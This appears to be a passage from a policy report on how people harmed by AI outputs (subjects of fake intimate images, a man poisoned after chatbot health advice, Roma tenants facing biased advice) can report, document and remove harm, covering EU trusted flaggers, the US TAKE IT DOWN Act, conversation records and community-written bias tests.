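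Governments could remove much of this burden without weakening the duties. They could agree on one form, with a short first notice and a fuller report later, and let a company send it to every authority at once. The EU already rewards companies for following a common standard. Under the European Commission's guidelines, authorities focus on whether signatories of the code on marking have carried out its measures. Companies that didn't sign should explain how their own measures compare, and can expect more requests for information and access. Authorities still need to test some signatories' products, because signing the code doesn't prove that their watermarks work.

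The burden of reporting depends mostly on the company's size. Suppose a report takes 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000, and a developer files 100 reports a year with each of three authorities. The total is $1.8 million, or 0.36% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, the threshold in New York's law. A start-up with $2 million in revenue that filed ten reports with each authority would spend $180,000, or 9%. A common form accepted by all three authorities would cut that to about 3%, and a one-page version for small firms could cut it further. The start-up should still have to report a death or a sexual image of a child.

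## Letting affected groups report, check and define harm

A provider can report only the harm it knows about, and many of the people its outputs harm are not its customers. A woman shown in a fake nude picture made with Marlin 2 may never have used the model. A Roma family may lose a flat because of what a chatbot told the landlord about Roma tenants. If a man falls ill after following a chatbot's advice, his wife and doctors may not know about the conversation.

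The people in fake images aren't only celebrities and politicians. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets that Fontana and colleagues identified in their study of Grok's sexualised images. What each person needs depends on the kind of harm:

| | Person in a fake image | Minority that a chatbot describes | Patient's family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find out | Usually by chance, from a friend or a search | By testing the chatbot, since members don't see the replies | From the patient or his phone |
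| Prove it | The file, the link and a signed detection result | Results of repeated tests | The conversation, its date and the model's version |
| Stop it | Removal by platforms, and a block on her photographs at the generator | A change to the model or its instructions | A correction, and a warning to others who received the same advice |
| Define it | Whether lack of consent is enough | Which statements demean the group | Which advice is dangerous |

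The hardest step for a woman shown in an intimate image is finding out that it is online. A company could search the web for pictures of her, but she would first have to give it a scan of her face, and a stalker could misuse the same software. Harlan, Jo and Crockett warn in *Mapping the Burden* (2026) that if she looks for the image herself, repeated searches can push it higher in search results and recommendations.

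### What users say they lack

Smith and colleagues asked 400 respondents how important 13 transparency features were and whether the AI tool they used offered each one. They converted importance to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. If a feature scores 90 for importance and half the respondents say it is available, the gap is 40 points.

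The average gap was 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for the people who build AI. Users were also the least likely to say that current practices reflect their needs very well. Their largest gap, at 55 points, was for an indication of how certain the system is about an answer. All three groups also had large gaps for information about training data and system prompts. Only 29% of users knew of system cards or had used one, compared with 73% of builders, so a test report on Marlin 2 published as a system card would reach few users.

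People's wishes also changed with the situation. When users imagined asking a low-stakes question, 12% chose a statement of what the system shouldn't be used for as one of the three most useful features, compared with 44% for a health question.

Only 8% of users in the health scenario chose a way to seek recourse, but this is weak evidence against complaint channels because respondents were imagining an answer on a screen rather than an injury that had already happened. All 250 users also worked with generative AI, so the survey has no separate group for people harmed by the outputs of a system they don't use. Respondents had to speak English, and only 12 came from the poorest of the three groups of countries that Smith and colleagues compared. The gaps also depend on what people believe is available, and the calculation for independent audits excludes the 121 of 400 respondents who didn't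 know whether these were available.

### Reporting to the provider

Chatbots commonly have a feedback button under each reply, so DeVerna, Yan and colleagues go too far when they write in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) that no channel lets users report harmful health advice. But users who click the button often get no answer, and people who don't use the chatbot can't report harm this way.

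A better form wouldn't require an account. The woman would submit a link to the picture, the signed record from the detection tool and a statement that she didn't consent. Marlin's developer, unlike the social network, could then look for the account that made the picture, refuse further edits of the same photograph, and test whether similar requests still succeed. Before blocking a photograph, the developer would need some evidence that she is the person in it. Otherwise, a politician's staff could use the form to stop satire.

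She should consider whether the police or a court might need the data as evidence before she asks the developer to delete everything. EU data protection law gives her a right to have unlawfully used personal data erased, but it also lets her ask the developer to keep the data and stop using it.

### Notices to platforms

The developer can't take the picture off a social network, so she has to notify the network. The Digital Services Act requires the network to accept electronic notices from anyone, confirm receipt, and explain its decision and how to contest it.

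Between February and May 2026, Harlan and colleagues followed the steps for reporting an intimate image on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. None of the seven gave a clear date for a decision. TikTok and X said they would hide reported content from the person who reported it, while others could still see it. A woman who can no longer see the picture she reported may therefore think it has been removed, but she can check from a browser where she isn't logged in. Snapchat's main option read "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which doesn't describe a fabricated image.

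None of the platforms defined consent, and the wording on Meta's services, X and Snapchat suggested that a nude picture counts as abuse only if someone shared it for revenge or to harass. A man who makes fake nudes of female colleagues for fun could argue that he had neither motive, although the women would suffer the same harm. People who have experienced this kind of abuse are well placed to point out that the motive shouldn't matter.

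Even repeated reports may not reach a person who can judge the context. The Integrity Institute (2026) told Meta's Oversight Board about an AI-made sexualised impersonation that several users had reported repeatedly. One of them appealed, but no human reviewer saw any of the reports.

The clearest test of removal is now out of date. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues posted on X 50 AI-generated nude pictures of people who don't exist. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement. X removed all the pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. In three weeks, it removed none of the pictures reported as non-consensual nudity.

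Because the pictures were of the same kind, the most likely explanation is that US law required platforms to act on copyright claims but didn't require them to remove intimate images. The audit covered one platform, so it doesn't show how others behaved. Copyright claims also didn't help most victims. A claimant must own the rights, for example because she took the original photograph, and must supply her full name and address.

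### Trusted flaggers

A victim in the EU can also ask an expert organisation to send the notice. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can recognise an organisation as a trusted flagger if the organisation has relevant expertise, is independent of online platforms, and works carefully and accurately. Platforms must give a trusted flagger's notices priority and decide on them without undue delay, but they don't have to agree with them. The regulator can suspend a flagger that sends too many inaccurate notices.

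The helpline that traced 45 pictures to Marlin 2 could apply for this status. If approved, it would have to publish a yearly report on how many notices it sent to each service, what kind of content they concerned and how the service responded. Researchers could use those reports to compare services, and a regulator could see which ones ignore expert notices.

The scheme has gaps that matter for AI. It covers only illegal content, so a flagger gets no priority for dangerous but lawful medical advice. It applies only to online platforms, which leaves out stand-alone image generators and chatbots, and it exempts the smallest platforms. It also provides no funding, so a helpline with three employees may spend so much time on notices that it answers fewer calls.

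American law has no equivalent to the EU's trusted flagger status, but Harlan and colleagues recommend that platforms treat victims' organisations as trusted flaggers. Crockett, a co-author, has an interest in the recommendation because Crockett advises two organisations in this field, StopNCII.org and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative. However, the EU scheme rests on the same reasoning.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

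The TAKE IT DOWN Act, enacted in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also given victims the right to have platforms remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the civil penalty is $53,088 per violation.

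A victim who gets no result within 48 hours of a takedown request can report the platform to the FTC, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. She will need to show when she made the request. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that platforms give every request a number and send status updates, but presents this as one way to comply.

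Two days is much better than three weeks, but still slow for a picture that is spreading. Li and colleagues note that attention to online content peaks within about 30 hours. A platform can therefore meet the deadline after most viewers have seen the picture. The duty to find "identical" copies may also not cover one that somebody has cropped or mirrored.

The Act reaches some of the companies that make the images. According to the National Law Review, it covers services that mainly host what users post and services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. Harlan and colleagues consider it unclear whether the Act covers other AI companies that build a generator but don't host its output. The Act punishes publishing a fake but not creating one, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it on their phone may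 commit no federal crime.

There is little evidence yet on whether platforms comply. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found some way to report fake intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store, though Bluesky appeared to require an account. Indicator did not test whether platforms removed reported images, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 audit since the duty took effect.

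A helpline could run such a test without creating any new images. It would record when it sends each real notice and check 48 hours later whether the picture is still up. If a platform removed all 60 of 60 pictures in time, the 3/*n* rule would put its failure rate below about 5%. The helpline should include notices that victims sent themselves, since a platform may respond faster to professionals than to victims.

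Cuevas and Ribeiro studied three forums where people make these images and found that new US regulation had not suppressed the activity, according to Fontana and colleagues. Requiring large platforms to remove the images can still help individual victims, even if it doesn't shrink those forums.

The strict deadline also invites misuse. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Indicator that heavy fines, little time and legal protection for mistaken removals push platforms to delete whatever anyone reports. She worries about the effect on trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech. Platforms don't have to offer an appeal.

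Suppose a platform receives 1,000 removal requests, of which 50 are false, and needs two days to review them. Hiding every reported post at once would take down 50 lawful posts for those two days, while waiting would leave 950 abusive pictures up. Hiding first is clearly better here, but a campaign of 5,000 false requests against trans users would make it more harmful than waiting. Congress could keep the deadline and add an appeal to a human reviewer, a penalty for knowingly false requests, and a duty to publish how many posts the platform restored.

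The Act covers only intimate images, so someone whose voice was cloned to advertise a fraudulent investment can't use it. A bill that would give people a way to get AI deepfakes removed has cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee, although a few senators raised free-speech concerns, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

### Access to conversation records

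People can request the removal of a public harmful output with just a link, but bad advice from a chatbot usually leaves no public trace. DeVerna and colleagues describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors didn't learn about the chatbot until he was well enough to explain, days into his treatment. They couldn't retrieve the conversation and concluded that they would never know exactly what advice he had received.

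Without the text of the conversation, nobody can tell whether the chatbot gave a dangerous answer by recommending bromide as food, or mentioned it as a chemical substitute and the man misunderstood, which might call for a clearer warning. DeVerna and colleagues therefore propose a right for people to obtain their own health conversations with chatbots, and a system that collects reports of harm as health authorities do for drug side effects.

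EU data protection law already entitles people to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month of asking. That is too long for a doctor treating a poisoned patient, and the copy may not include the model's version or the hidden instructions in use at the time. Anyone can edit an exported text file, but if the provider signed it, as detection services must sign their results on request, a hospital or court could check that nobody had changed it.

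Families have weaker rights to a dead relative's chatbot records. The EU's data protection law doesn't apply to the dead and leaves the matter to member states. The Raines' lawsuit depends on months of their son's messages, and parents without the password to a child's phone might have no case. But the dead person may have told the chatbot things he kept from his family. A coroner or other independent official could read the record and release only the parts that bear on the death.

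Collecting reports would reveal patterns that no single doctor can see. For example, 12 cases of bromide poisoning in a national database would be reason to test every large chatbot that week, even if each hospital had seen only one case and thought it a curiosity. But such reports can't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many people received the same advice.

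### Tests that communities write

The Roma family has no link or conversation to send, because the landlord has the chat. A Roma organisation could instead test the chatbot. Suppose its members write 200 descriptions of people who want to rent a flat, and make two versions of each that differ only in the surname, with one surname suggesting that the applicant is Roma and the other not. They enter each version in a new conversation and ask the chatbot whether the landlord should accept the applicant.

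The chatbot gives both applicants the same advice in 166 pairs. In 26 pairs it advises against only the applicant with the Roma surname, and in eight against only the other applicant. If the surname made no difference, the 34 unequal pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in 1,000.

An engineer could run this test, but she might not know which surnames a landlord in Slovakia would recognise as Roma, or which polite phrases local landlords use to turn Roma people away. Speakers of a language should also write the prompts used to test it, because a translated English test will contain translations of English insults and miss the ones those speakers use.

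The organisation can publish the 26–8 result, give the provider some of the pairs and keep the rest secret for a second test after the provider changes the model.

### Panels and their results

Groups can also take part when a company is deciding what its system should do, before anyone writes a test. After their survey, Smith and colleagues invited 20 users to three two-hour online sessions, at $40 a session. In the first session, participants listed what they wanted to know about AI systems, read three cases in which AI had misled someone, and voted on what would have helped. They favoured sources, explanations in everyday language and confidence scores. For high-stakes questions, they also wanted a clear statement of what the system shouldn't be used for. Smith and colleagues don't report that any developer changed a product as a result.

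Public input has led at least one developer to change its models' rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose statements and vote on other people's, and they cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a set of rules, then trained one model on these and another on Anthropic's own rules. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from this project, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

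One added principle is a modest result, but readers can trace it from the public's statements to a product. The method works less well for small minorities. A group making up 1% of the population would have about ten members in such a panel, and a rule that favours broadly popular statements can filter out a concern that only those ten share. A panel defining harm to Roma people or to victims of image abuse should consist mostly of people from the group concerned.

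Formal standards are harder to influence. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for the AI Act, and companies that follow the official ones will be presumed to comply. ANEC, which represents consumers in this process, can take part in meetings and comment on drafts, but only the national standards bodies can vote. A victims' organisation that wanted to change one definition might have to attend meetings for years and persuade delegates from several countries. Few such organisations could afford that without public money for travel and staff.

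### Representation, pay and distress

No organisation speaks for everyone in its community. Members of the same group often disagree about which slurs are harmful, as annotators in earlier studies did. Sex workers who publish their own pictures may fear automatic removal, while women's shelters may demand it. A provider can consult only one side and still truthfully say that it asked affected people, so it should invite several organisations, as well as individuals who belong to none, and publish the minority view alongside the majority's. These groups can decide what to test and propose definitions of harm, but a legislature has to decide what is illegal.

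A company may also consult affected groups and change nothing. Smith and colleagues warn that participation can become extractive or tokenistic unless it shifts influence over what companies build. A simple safeguard would be to require the provider to publish, within 60 days, which proposals it accepted, which it rejected and why, and what happened when it repeated the tests. The provider could still reject every proposal, but journalists and regulators could read its reasons.

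Companies often get this work free from people who have already suffered the harm. Paying them would cost little. At the $20 an hour that Smith and colleagues paid their panel, hiring ten speakers of a language for 15 hours each to work on prompts and scoring would cost $3,000, or $72,000 for all 24 official EU languages. The money should come from a common fund like the one for independent researchers.

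Testers from the targeted group spend hours reading abuse about people like themselves, and the distress this causes is harder to make up for with money. In their audit of X, Li and colleagues used invented people and limited the reach of the posts to reduce the risk to users and moderators. Other organisers can use software to sort the obvious cases, blur images by default, keep shifts short, and pay testers in full even if they stop early. They should never require a victim to look at pictures of herself. But they shouldn't exclude survivors to protect them, since survivors may know the phrases abusers use to get past a filter. Organisers should describe the material clearly beforehand and let survivors decide whether to take part.
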